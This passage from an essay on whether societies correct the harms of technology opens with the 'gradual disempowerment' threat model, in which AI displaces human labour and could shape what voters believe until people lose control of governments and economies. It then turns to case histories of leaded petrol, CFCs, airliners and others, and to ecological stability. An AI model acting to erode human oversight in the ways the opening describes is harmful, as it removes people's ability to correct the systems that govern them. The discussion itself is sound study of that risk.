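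Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government that collected its revenue from AI companies and kept order with automated weapons and surveillance would have less reason to care what citizens thought. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable because they need little from their citizens. They argue that dependence on people also limited harmful ideologies, since an ideology that destroyed its followers eventually had nobody left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

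This argument concerns the fourth step of the corrective loop, the response. People might see the harm and know its cause but have no way to make anyone act. In Acemoglu and Johnson's history, workers won a share of the gains from machines partly because employers needed their labor. If AI let employers do without workers, a strike would achieve nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one healthy institution to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. If wages collapsed, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them. The same could happen if people relied on the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, since it would gain more control over what they read and hear.

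### Whether people would let it happen

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to reverse such an obviously bad outcome. If people were starving while the economy served machines, that campaign would seem easy to run. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that by then AI might shape what voters believe, and votes might no longer control what the government does. That is possible, but only if the decline goes far before most people object.

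Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out the negative feedback that would hinder it. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects new technology to provoke political movements and conflict. People may also react before the harm arrives, because they act on what they expect. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

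He overstates the omission, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks between institutions at length and explain how each might fail. But they don't show how likely the failures are, and his criticism is fair on that point. Even so, the opposition he expects might not correct the problem. One of his own examples is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. That is positive feedback, and a panic over AI could likewise do harm without making AI safer.

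In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why people could not deal with these problems as they emerge. He guesses that they are ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe than either misalignment or a small group seizing extreme power. He also thinks it could be a mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI, if the AI is aligned and makes them better than selfish and fallible people do. This is a fair objection to treating every loss of human control as a disaster. But if the decisions turned out badly, people would still need a way to take back control.

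People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI, but they could lose those shares if a government stopped protecting their property. People who could no longer sell their labour would then be unable to earn back what they lost, as workers can. More encouragingly, democratic governments treat retired people relatively well because they vote, even though they do little paid work. But those governments still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it needs hardly anyone's labour.

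If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully represented their interests, they might notice the decline sooner and organise against it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors doubts that this would be enough, though he isn't certain. He says it depends on whether people find it easier or harder to cooperate when everyone becomes smarter. In his example, several small states in an arms race might use brilliant AI diplomats to reach a settlement that human negotiators had missed. But the diplomats might also compete to make threats that nobody could withdraw, and a state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated agreement for fear of being tricked.

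Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome they fear, but they suggest that governments could watch for it by tracking labour's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. A lasting fall in labour's share would be an important sign because that share has been so stable. But it would also be ambiguous, since the same fall could occur while people grew richer from investments and kept full control of their governments.

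## What the history of harmful technologies shows

All four camps appeal to the past. Even Nielsen, who fears that superintelligence will create problems faster than people can deal with them, thinks people have done "surprisingly well" so far at addressing the problems that science and technology create. Whether he is right depends on how long people took to correct these problems and how much harm they suffered in the meantime.

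### Eight cases on the same dates

The table below compares eight technologies. A credible warning comes from somebody with evidence or relevant expertise and is about the harm that later mattered. An effective response is one that reduced the harm, so an unenforced law doesn't count. Nobody can say exactly when a pollutant that builds up over decades began to do harm, but it can't have been before the technology was introduced, so the years from introduction to effective response are the longest the response delay could have been. The next column gives the years from the warning to the effective response, since people can't act on a danger nobody has noticed.

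| Technology | Introduced | First credible warning | First effective response | Response delay, at most | From warning to response | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1807 | 1817 | 1852 | 45 years | 35 years | Steamboats are nearly gone, and inspected boilers seldom explode |
| Coal smoke (London) | By the 1280s | 1661 | 1956 | About 670 years | 295 years | Coal smoke is nearly gone, but other air pollution persists |
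| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | 1975 | 52 years | 53 years | No country sells it for cars, but lead remains in soil |
| CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | 1978 | 48 years | 4 years | Production has nearly ended, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | 4 years | Under 1 year | Doctors prescribe it under strict controls |
| Jet airliners | 1952 | 1953 | 1954 | 2 years | 1 year | About 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights |
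| Antibiotics (resistance) | 1942 | 1945 | None worldwide | Still open | 81 years so far | Resistance kills over a million people a year |
| Fossil fuels (carbon dioxide) | 1700s | 1965 | None worldwide | Still open | 61 years so far | Emissions are near a record high |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. American steamboats, for example, began carrying paying passengers in 1807, and a committee in Philadelphia recommended regular boiler inspections in 1817. By 1848, about 230 explosions had killed more than 2,500 people, according to John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). The harm was obvious, but nobody was sure why boilers burst, and many members of Congress doubted they had the right to regulate private property. Congress's first law, in 1838, required inspections without specifying what inspectors should test. Only the law of 1852, which required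 pressure tests and licensed engineers, brought deaths down.

London's smoke is a more ambiguous case. People were complaining about it by the 1280s, and in 1661 the writer John Evelyn published a pamphlet blaming it for lung disease. Victorian laws restricted smoke from factory chimneys but not household fires. In December 1952 a five-day smog killed at least 4,000 people, and some later estimates run to 12,000. Four years later Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which let councils ban smoky fuel in homes and helped householders pay for new grates. But smoke had been declining for decades as households switched to gas and electricity, so the law accounts for only part of the improvement.

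Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. A West German company began selling it in October 1957 and kept selling it after doctors reported that it damaged nerves. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it within two weeks. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies, so even one of the fastest corrections in the table came too late for many people. Few of those babies were American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. Her refusal was anticipatory correction, although she did not know about the birth defects.

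Correction has partly worked in the two open cases. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, as Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture. For decades chemists kept ahead of resistance by finding new antibiotics, much as Julian Simon would have predicted, but discoveries then slowed. Local measures have worked. After Denmark banned an antibiotic that farmers fed to chickens to make them grow, the share of one species of chicken gut bacteria that resisted a related hospital drug fell from 73 to 6 per cent in five years. But the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021.

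The table's count for carbon dioxide starts in 1965, when scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned him about it. The chemist who calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 had expected the warming to be pleasant. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have more than tripled since 1965, but policies and cheaper clean energy have slowed the growth. The United Nations' *Emissions Gap Report* for 2025 estimated that the world was on course for about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C a decade earlier. Someone who counts that as an effective response could consider the case closed, although the harm is still growing.

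### Airliners

The Comet, the first jet airliner, had been in service in Britain for a year when one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Investigators mostly blamed the weather. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35.

Harm like this takes no effort to detect, because people always notice when an airliner disappears. Tracing the cause was much harder. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers, who thought fire was the most likely cause, made about 50 modifications. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, with 21 people on board. The corrective loop had failed at its last step, but the failure was so obvious that the search for the cause began again at once. This time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, without which it could not carry passengers.

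Investigators at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped water into its cabin to imitate the pressure changes of a flight. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, far sooner than its designers had expected. The Elba aircraft had made about 1,290 flights. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and small cracks had grown where the stress was greatest, near the corners of openings such as windows. A public inquiry published the findings, so Boeing and other competitors could learn from them. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, but by then its makers had lost most of their market to the Americans.

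Investigators have since repeated this process for thousands of less famous accidents. According to a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz, the United States had about 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two a decade later. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025. Eight were fatal, or about 0.2 per million flights. The 1959 figure covers only one country and relatively few jet flights, but these limits can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22.

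Improvement isn't automatic, even in aviation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators estimated that the aircraft might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the airline association's concern that late investigations are holding back improvements. Accidents killed 394 people that year.

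### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed CFCs for refrigerators in 1928. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so for more than forty years they seemed one of the safest products of the chemical industry. Nobody could have detected the harm they caused by watching the people who used them.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about where the gases ended up. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃), which shields the ground from that light, in two steps:

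1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

Molina and Rowland had predicted the harm and identified its cause before anyone detected it. American consumers responded to the forecast by buying fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosols that used CFCs. World production of CFCs fell for a few years but then rose again as other uses grew. In 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors.

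In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it completely. When they signed the protocol, scientists were still making the aircraft measurements that would prove chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health, but spent the next decade fighting regulation and stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would phase out CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's money in the air* (1997), attribute this change to commercial interest. CFCs brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue, and the company was better placed than its competitors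 to sell substitutes at a higher price, provided that a treaty bound everybody. New evidence arrived at the same time, so it is hard to separate commercial interest from a response to the evidence. But the evidence of 1974 alone had not changed the company's policy.

The Montreal Protocol has clearly reduced the harm to the ozone layer. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising instead of falling, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the increase soon stopped. The substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments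 agreed to reduce those as well.

The Antarctic ozone layer is forecast to recover 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, even though people responded unusually quickly.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Herbert Needleman is not a neutral witness, because he was central to the later dispute and the industry attacked his research. But much of the account rests on letters and transcripts from the time.

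In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General, the country's chief public health officer, asked General Motors about it. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted the company had no experimental data. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning within days, after hallucinations and paranoia, and 35 others fell ill. New York banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturers suspended sales.

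In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning from petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Frank Howard, of the company that made the lead additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and that research must continue. The government did no such research, and for the next forty years the industry funded all the studies of the additive.

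The loop had now failed at detection, partly because the industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, wrongly concluded that lead in the body was natural. He had compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory and found lead in both groups. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but their food and utensils also contained lead. To learn what lead does, he needed a comparison group without any in their bodies, and by then there were probably no such people.

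Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, discovered the error because lead kept contaminating his samples. He measured it in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies, and in 1965 he argued that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their preindustrial ancestors. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended their contracts with him.

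The response finally came because lead interfered with the control of other pollutants. In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share of the additive business eight years earlier, announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so cars with one needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a reduction in lead on health grounds, because it feared somebody might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The additive's manufacturers sued and eventually lost. Japan had already begun to regulate leaded petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

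The response worked. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent. The evidence from Shanghai is even clearer. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that after the city began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, the share of its children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year.

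Poorer countries mostly had to wait longer for leaded petrol to be phased out. In 2002, 117 countries were still using it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP led a campaign that trained officials, tested people's blood and helped refineries to convert. Algeria was the last country to stop using leaded petrol, in July 2021, 98 years after it was first sold.

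During that century, cars, ships and planes released more than nine million tonnes of lead. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's people had enough lead in their blood to call for action by today's standards. Other estimates concern the United States:

- *The Nation* estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures from petrol between 1927 and 1987 (The Nation (2000)).
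- More than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to high levels in early childhood, as McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, calculated. MedicalBrief gives their estimate of the damage as 2.6 IQ points per person on average, or 824 million points in all.
- A later study by the same three researchers found that the generation born between 1965 and 1980 probably suffered the greatest losses in mental health (Duke University's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024)).

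Blood tests can't distinguish lead from petrol from lead from paint and pipes, so petrol did not cause all of this harm. UNEP's figure of 1.2 million premature deaths prevented each year also depends on a model of what would have happened without the bans. Even if these estimates are several times too high, the harm was enormous, and most of it is irreversible. The damage to children's brains is permanent, and lead from old exhaust still makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's air, because wind and traffic stir it up from the soil.

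People did not need to accept the harm from leaded petrol to have better engines. In 1921 Midgley had driven to a conference on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol, which also prevented knocking. The mixture was expensive at the time, and nobody could patent it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as dangerous. Competition might otherwise have brought a safer product to market, but the order stopped competitors from telling customers why theirs was safer.

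### Late lessons and false alarms

Leaded petrol is one of the cases in the most systematic collection of such histories, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, from 2001, covered 14 cases, including asbestos, acid rain and mad cow disease. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do (European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*). In most cases, people had enough evidence to act much earlier than they did, and the product's makers often obstructed them.

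These histories show convincingly how correction fails, but they can't show how often, because the editors and their advisers chose the cases, and nearly all were what they called "false negatives", in which somebody gave a warning and nobody took preventive action. The agency also chose contributors who had been heavily involved in their subjects, so they had expert knowledge and sometimes a side to defend.

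Critics of precaution complain of the opposite, that governments waste money and lives regulating harmless things. For the first volume, the editors invited industry to send examples and received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 alleged cases of unnecessary regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Many of the cases came from books by Aaron Wildavsky and other critics. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist.

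Only four of the 88 supposed false alarms were in fact false. About a third were real risks. For example, a government research programme found that acid rain, which critics had called harmless to American forests, damaged high-altitude spruce and fir. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases where avoiding one risk would have created another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers.

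The finding casts serious doubt on the critics' lists, but it does not establish that false alarms are rare. A baseless fear did not count as a false alarm if regulators ignored it. This rule excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which scared many British parents out of vaccinating their children. Under the four fates described earlier, that claim belongs with the problems that were never real. The count also depends on how much proof is needed to call an alarm false. Hansen and Tickner listed brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, and the agency had issued warnings about it. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link.

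Only two of the four confirmed cases concerned the side effects of a technology: the warning labels on the artificial sweetener saccharin and the reluctance to allow irradiated food. The other two were fears of natural diseases, which led to a 1976 programme to vaccinate all Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came and a decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. We can't calculate a rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many regulations Hansen and Tickner would have had to examine to find all the unnecessary ones.

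### Pollution and income

To avoid relying on hand-picked cases, economists have measured pollution in many countries at once. This work produced the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country's income grows. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger first found this pattern in a 1991 paper on free trade between the United States and Mexico. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), they used measurements of city air and river water from dozens of countries. They fitted a cubic equation in income for each pollutant, which allowed the curve to turn downwards if the data did. Most pollutants began to fall before a country's income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars.

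If the pattern is general, it is good evidence for the optimists, because it covers ordinary pollution as well as famous disasters. But Grossman and Krueger did not think the process was automatic. They suspected it happened mainly because richer citizens demand stricter laws.

The Australian economist David Stern thinks the statistics are too weak to support a general pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004), he argued that income and pollution both drift over time, so they can appear related when neither affects the other, and that many studies did not test for this. The results also depend heavily on which countries a study includes. Stern and Michael Common had found that sulphur emissions in rich countries began to fall at an income of about $9,000 a person. When they added poorer countries, the turning point rose to about $101,000, far above the income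 of any large country, so in practice emissions kept rising with income.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Grossman and Krueger measured the concentration of pollution in city air, which can fall when factories build taller chimneys or move away. Stern and Common measured each country's total sulphur emissions, but a rich country can reduce even those by importing goods from countries with dirtier factories. Stern also noted that some developing countries were adopting cleaner standards soon after rich ones did, at much lower incomes. This suggests that laws and technology matter more than reaching a particular income.

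The curve fits London's smoke fairly well and carbon dioxide badly. It roughly fits leaded petrol, because rich countries gave it up first. Where the curve holds, it describes how much pollution people release or breathe each year, not the damage that has already accumulated. American lead emissions are now a tiny fraction of their peak, but lead from earlier emissions is still in the soil.

### Cases that nobody counts

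Both optimists and pessimists argue mostly from famous cases, which tend to be the dramatic ones. People remember the Comet airliner because it crashed and engineers worked out why, and leaded petrol because of a scandal. Histories leave out the dangerous kitchen appliance that its maker quietly redesigned after a few complaints, and the chemical that shortens lives slightly without anyone noticing. Nobody knows whether these quiet fixes or unnoticed harms are more common, so the full record could be better or worse than the famous cases suggest. The eight cases in the table have the same defect, since all are well known and did serious harm.

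A further bias affects the worst outcomes. No technology has yet wiped out humanity or permanently ruined civilisation. To see how much comfort this gives, suppose that people have introduced 100 potentially ruinous technologies, each independently having the same chance *p* of causing ruin. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make the actual record less than 5 per cent likely, so the largest value that survives is the solution of:

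(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A perfect record over 100 technologies is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of ruin as high as about 3 per cent each. At that risk, the chance of getting through the next 20 without ruin is about 54 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't establish that. The record is even weaker evidence if the risks weren't independent. Avoiding ruin from nuclear bombs and from nuclear missiles, for example, depends on the same governments staying deterred. If the 100 technologies amount to only 20 independent trials, the upper limit on the risk rises from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent.

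Survivorship may further weaken the evidence from past technologies. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each introduce 100 technologies, each with a 3 per cent risk of destroying the civilisation, and another 1,000 for which the risk is 0.01 per cent. About 48 of the first group survive and about 990 of the second. Historians in every surviving civilisation find no ruin in their past, so the record is the same in both groups. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people therefore tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. If observers could never have seen any other record, the calculation that gave 3 per cent no longer rules anything out.

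The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In the example, far more of the survivors live in the safer group. Someone who first thought the two groups equally likely, and then treated survival as evidence, would favour the safer one by about 20 to 1. On this view survival is evidence, and the 3 per cent bound stands. The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as something they have learned. Even if Thomas is right, the bound is too loose to be reassuring about a technology that could kill everybody.

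Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine is about a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If the chemical industry had chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to understand it. Thomas Midgley, who led the development of CFCs, chose them for reasons unrelated to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol's success in correcting the problem therefore depended partly on luck.

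### Fast and slow correction

Nielsen's conditions, such as whether the harm is quick, visible and borne by the buyer, fit most of the eight cases. The Comet's passengers died within seconds, and everybody knew which aircraft they had been on. Lead in petrol slowly harmed children, who had not bought it, in ways no parent could see. But steamboat explosions also killed paying passengers suddenly and in public, and correction still took decades. One difference is that by 1954 a government official could ground an aircraft by withdrawing its certificate. In 1817 nobody had comparable power over boilers, and Americans spent much of the next 35 years arguing about whether to create it.

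Having a substitute seems to matter as much as visibility. In 1978 people could replace most CFC sprays with pumps and other gases. Patients who gave up thalidomide could take another sedative or none. Nobody has found an equally good replacement for antibiotics, and replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and heating systems worldwide. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, and it helps explain why coal fires outlasted so many complaints. But a substitute isn't enough by itself, since leaded petrol came onto the market even though alcohol blends were available.

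In that case, a powerful company's interests changed. The comparison is unusually clear because DuPont produced both CFCs and the lead additive. It gave up CFCs when it expected to profit from replacements, but it fought for leaded petrol in court. Needleman remembered a DuPont employee telling him, over dinner and a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend $100 million developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is one man's recollection of an informal conversation, but it fits what the company did. General Motors turned against lead only when it needed unleaded petrol for its own cars.

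Independent measurement was also important. The government had no research of its own on leaded petrol for forty years, and the industry's scientist had a theory under which ordinary exposure could never look abnormal. The scientists who raised the alarm about CFCs and the investigators at Farnborough did not depend on the companies whose products they studied. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* adds that some scientists resist precaution without any commercial motive, because they want very strong evidence before they accept that something is harmful. That standard protects science from error, but it can leave people exposed for decades when the harm is slow to appear.

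Like Nielsen's examples, the eight cases illustrate these explanations but don't test them. A proper test would need a dataset that nobody has built. Researchers would first list the technologies that came into wide use over some period, such as 1850 to 2000, from sources that don't depend on fame, like patent classes and trade statistics. They would then draw a few hundred at random, including many that never caused a scandal. For each harm, they would record the five dates of the corrective loop, the amount of harm each year, and any new harm the remedy caused. Other researchers could then rate each harm blind on Nielsen's conditions, the number of producers, and the availability of substitutes.

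Harms that nobody has corrected would have to stay in the calculation, with their delays recorded as "at least" so many years, because leaving them out makes correction look faster than it is. Among the six corrected cases in the table, the median time from warning to response is about 20 years. Adding antibiotic resistance and carbon dioxide raises it to 44 years, however long those two eventually take.

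Such a dataset could show whether most harms get corrected, how much damage they do first and whether the remedies are better than the original problem. Researchers could also use it to test whether features observable early on predict how long correction takes. It would not settle the argument about technologies that could end civilisation, because no sample could include one that had done so.

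## Whether ecosystems regulate themselves, and what follows for technology

Ecologists have largely abandoned the simple form of the claim that ecosystems correct disturbances. Some people who expect technology's harms to correct themselves rely on that claim. They point out that forests grow back after fires and rabbits don't overrun the earth, and that nature has been recovering for much longer than industry has existed. If ecosystems correct disturbances, and a society with advanced technology works like an ecosystem, people might have less to fear from new inventions. Ecologists' reasons for abandoning the claim also bear on whether such a society works like an ecosystem.

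### The balance of nature

The idea that nature keeps itself in balance is much older than ecology. *The "Balance of Nature"* (Simberloff, 2014) traces it to the ancient Greeks. Herodotus thought the gods had given predators fewer young than their prey so that neither would die out. By the early twentieth century, scientists were explaining the balance with biology instead. The American botanist Frederic Clements compared a community of plants to a single organism. He thought it recovered from a fire much as a body heals a wound, with plants returning in a predictable order until they reached a "climax" suited to the local climate.

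Another American botanist, Henry Gleason, thought a forest was only a collection of species that had happened to arrive and could survive there. If Clements was right, the species in a community should appear and disappear together as one climbs a mountain. In the 1950s Robert Whittaker counted trees in the Great Smoky Mountains and found that each species thinned out at its own elevation. Fossil pollen shows that when the last ice age ended, North American trees also spread north at different speeds, forming forests unlike any that exist today. Ecologists ignored Gleason at first, but by the early 1970s most had accepted his view, according to Simberloff.

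The British ecologist Charles Elton, who studied cycles in animal populations, had the same doubts. He wrote in 1930 that the balance of nature "does not exist, and perhaps never has existed". People who disagreed pointed out that most species neither multiply without limit nor die out. Paul Ehrlich, who later lost the bet with Julian Simon, ridiculed this argument in 1967 with his colleague Charles Birch. The argument is weak because every living species has avoided extinction so far, whether or not anything regulates its numbers.

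Simberloff reports that academic ecologists now consider the phrase "balance of nature" useless because it has so many different meanings. Kricher (2009) says the idea rests on "belief, not data". But ecologists can reject an overall balance and still accept that particular feedbacks regulate particular populations.

### How populations regulate themselves

The simplest of these feedbacks is density dependence, in which crowded animals have fewer young or die sooner. Suppose an island has nest holes for 100 pairs of birds. If 40 pairs live there, they all breed and the population grows, but if 160 do, 60 can't breed and the population shrinks.

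Density dependence can cause a population to crash. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. They lived on lichen that had built up over many years, and by 1963 there were about 6,000 of them. Then the food ran short, a severe winter came, and only 42 survived. The herd later died out. Lack of food did limit the population, but too late, and such a delay can make a simple feedback produce violent swings.

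Predators and prey also regulate each other. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently described this with a pair of equations. If *x* is the number of hares and *y* the number of lynx, then:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *my*

Here *a* is the rate at which hares multiply when there are no lynx, *b* is how readily lynx catch hares, *c* is how readily those catches lead to new lynx, and *m* is the rate at which lynx die without food. Neither population changes when *x* = *m*/*c* and *y* = *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01, *c* is 0.001 and *m* is 0.2, the populations stay constant at 200 hares and 50 lynx.

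From any other starting point, the populations repeat the same cycle forever and never settle at 200 and 50. Plentiful hares feed more lynx, the lynx eat most of the hares, the lynx starve, and the hares recover. If a disease then kills half the hares, the populations usually move to a different cycle and stay on it. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, compares this to a pendulum without friction. The model contains negative feedback, but nothing in it brings the populations back to their earlier cycle.

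The equations also show how an obvious way to reduce a population can increase it. Suppose hunters kill hares and lynx at the same rate, so that *a* falls to 0.4 and *m* rises to 0.3. The balance point moves to 300 hares and 40 lynx, so the average number of hares rises. For the same reason, an insecticide that kills a pest's predators as well as the pest can leave a farmer with more pests.

Holling considered the model's assumptions very unrealistic. Adding a delay of one generation between the hunting and its effect makes the swings grow until a species dies out. He and a colleague built a more realistic simulation in which some prey were easier to catch than others, so the harder ones often escaped when predators became numerous. The populations then settled down if they started within a certain range; otherwise, the prey went extinct.

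### Whether complexity makes ecosystems stable

Real ecosystems contain hundreds or thousands of species. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts that most ecologists in the 1950s believed this complexity made ecosystems stable. For example, a fox that can eat many kinds of prey is less affected by the loss of one. In 1970 Mark Gardner and W. Ross Ashby used a computer to test whether complexity makes systems in general more stable. They connected a few variables at random and found that the system suddenly became unstable when they added too many links.

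Robert May, an Australian physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out the mathematics for large systems in 1972. He imagined an ecosystem at equilibrium in which each species, left alone, would recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. He then connected the species at random and asked whether the whole would still recover. For a large system, he found that it almost certainly will if

σ√(*SC*) < 1

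and almost certainly won't if σ√(*SC*) is greater than 1. The symbols mean:

- ***S*** is the number of species.
- ***C***, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another.
- **σ** is the typical strength of those effects, compared with each species' own rate of recovery. More exactly, it is the standard deviation of a random distribution centred on zero, so helpful and harmful effects are equally common.

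The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. About *SC* other species affect each species, some raising its population and others lowering it, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number. Once that effect outweighs the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance grows.

With *C* at 0.1 and 100 species, √(*SC*) is √10, or about 3.16, so σ must stay below about 0.32. With 400 species, it must stay below about 0.16. An ecosystem with four times as many species is therefore stable only if the species' typical effects on one another are half as strong.

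May concluded that real ecosystems, such as rainforests, must differ from random ones in ways that keep them stable. One difference he suggested was that species interact in separate groups. In Gardner and Ashby's trials, communities of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links were almost never stable, but 35 per cent were stable when the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four.

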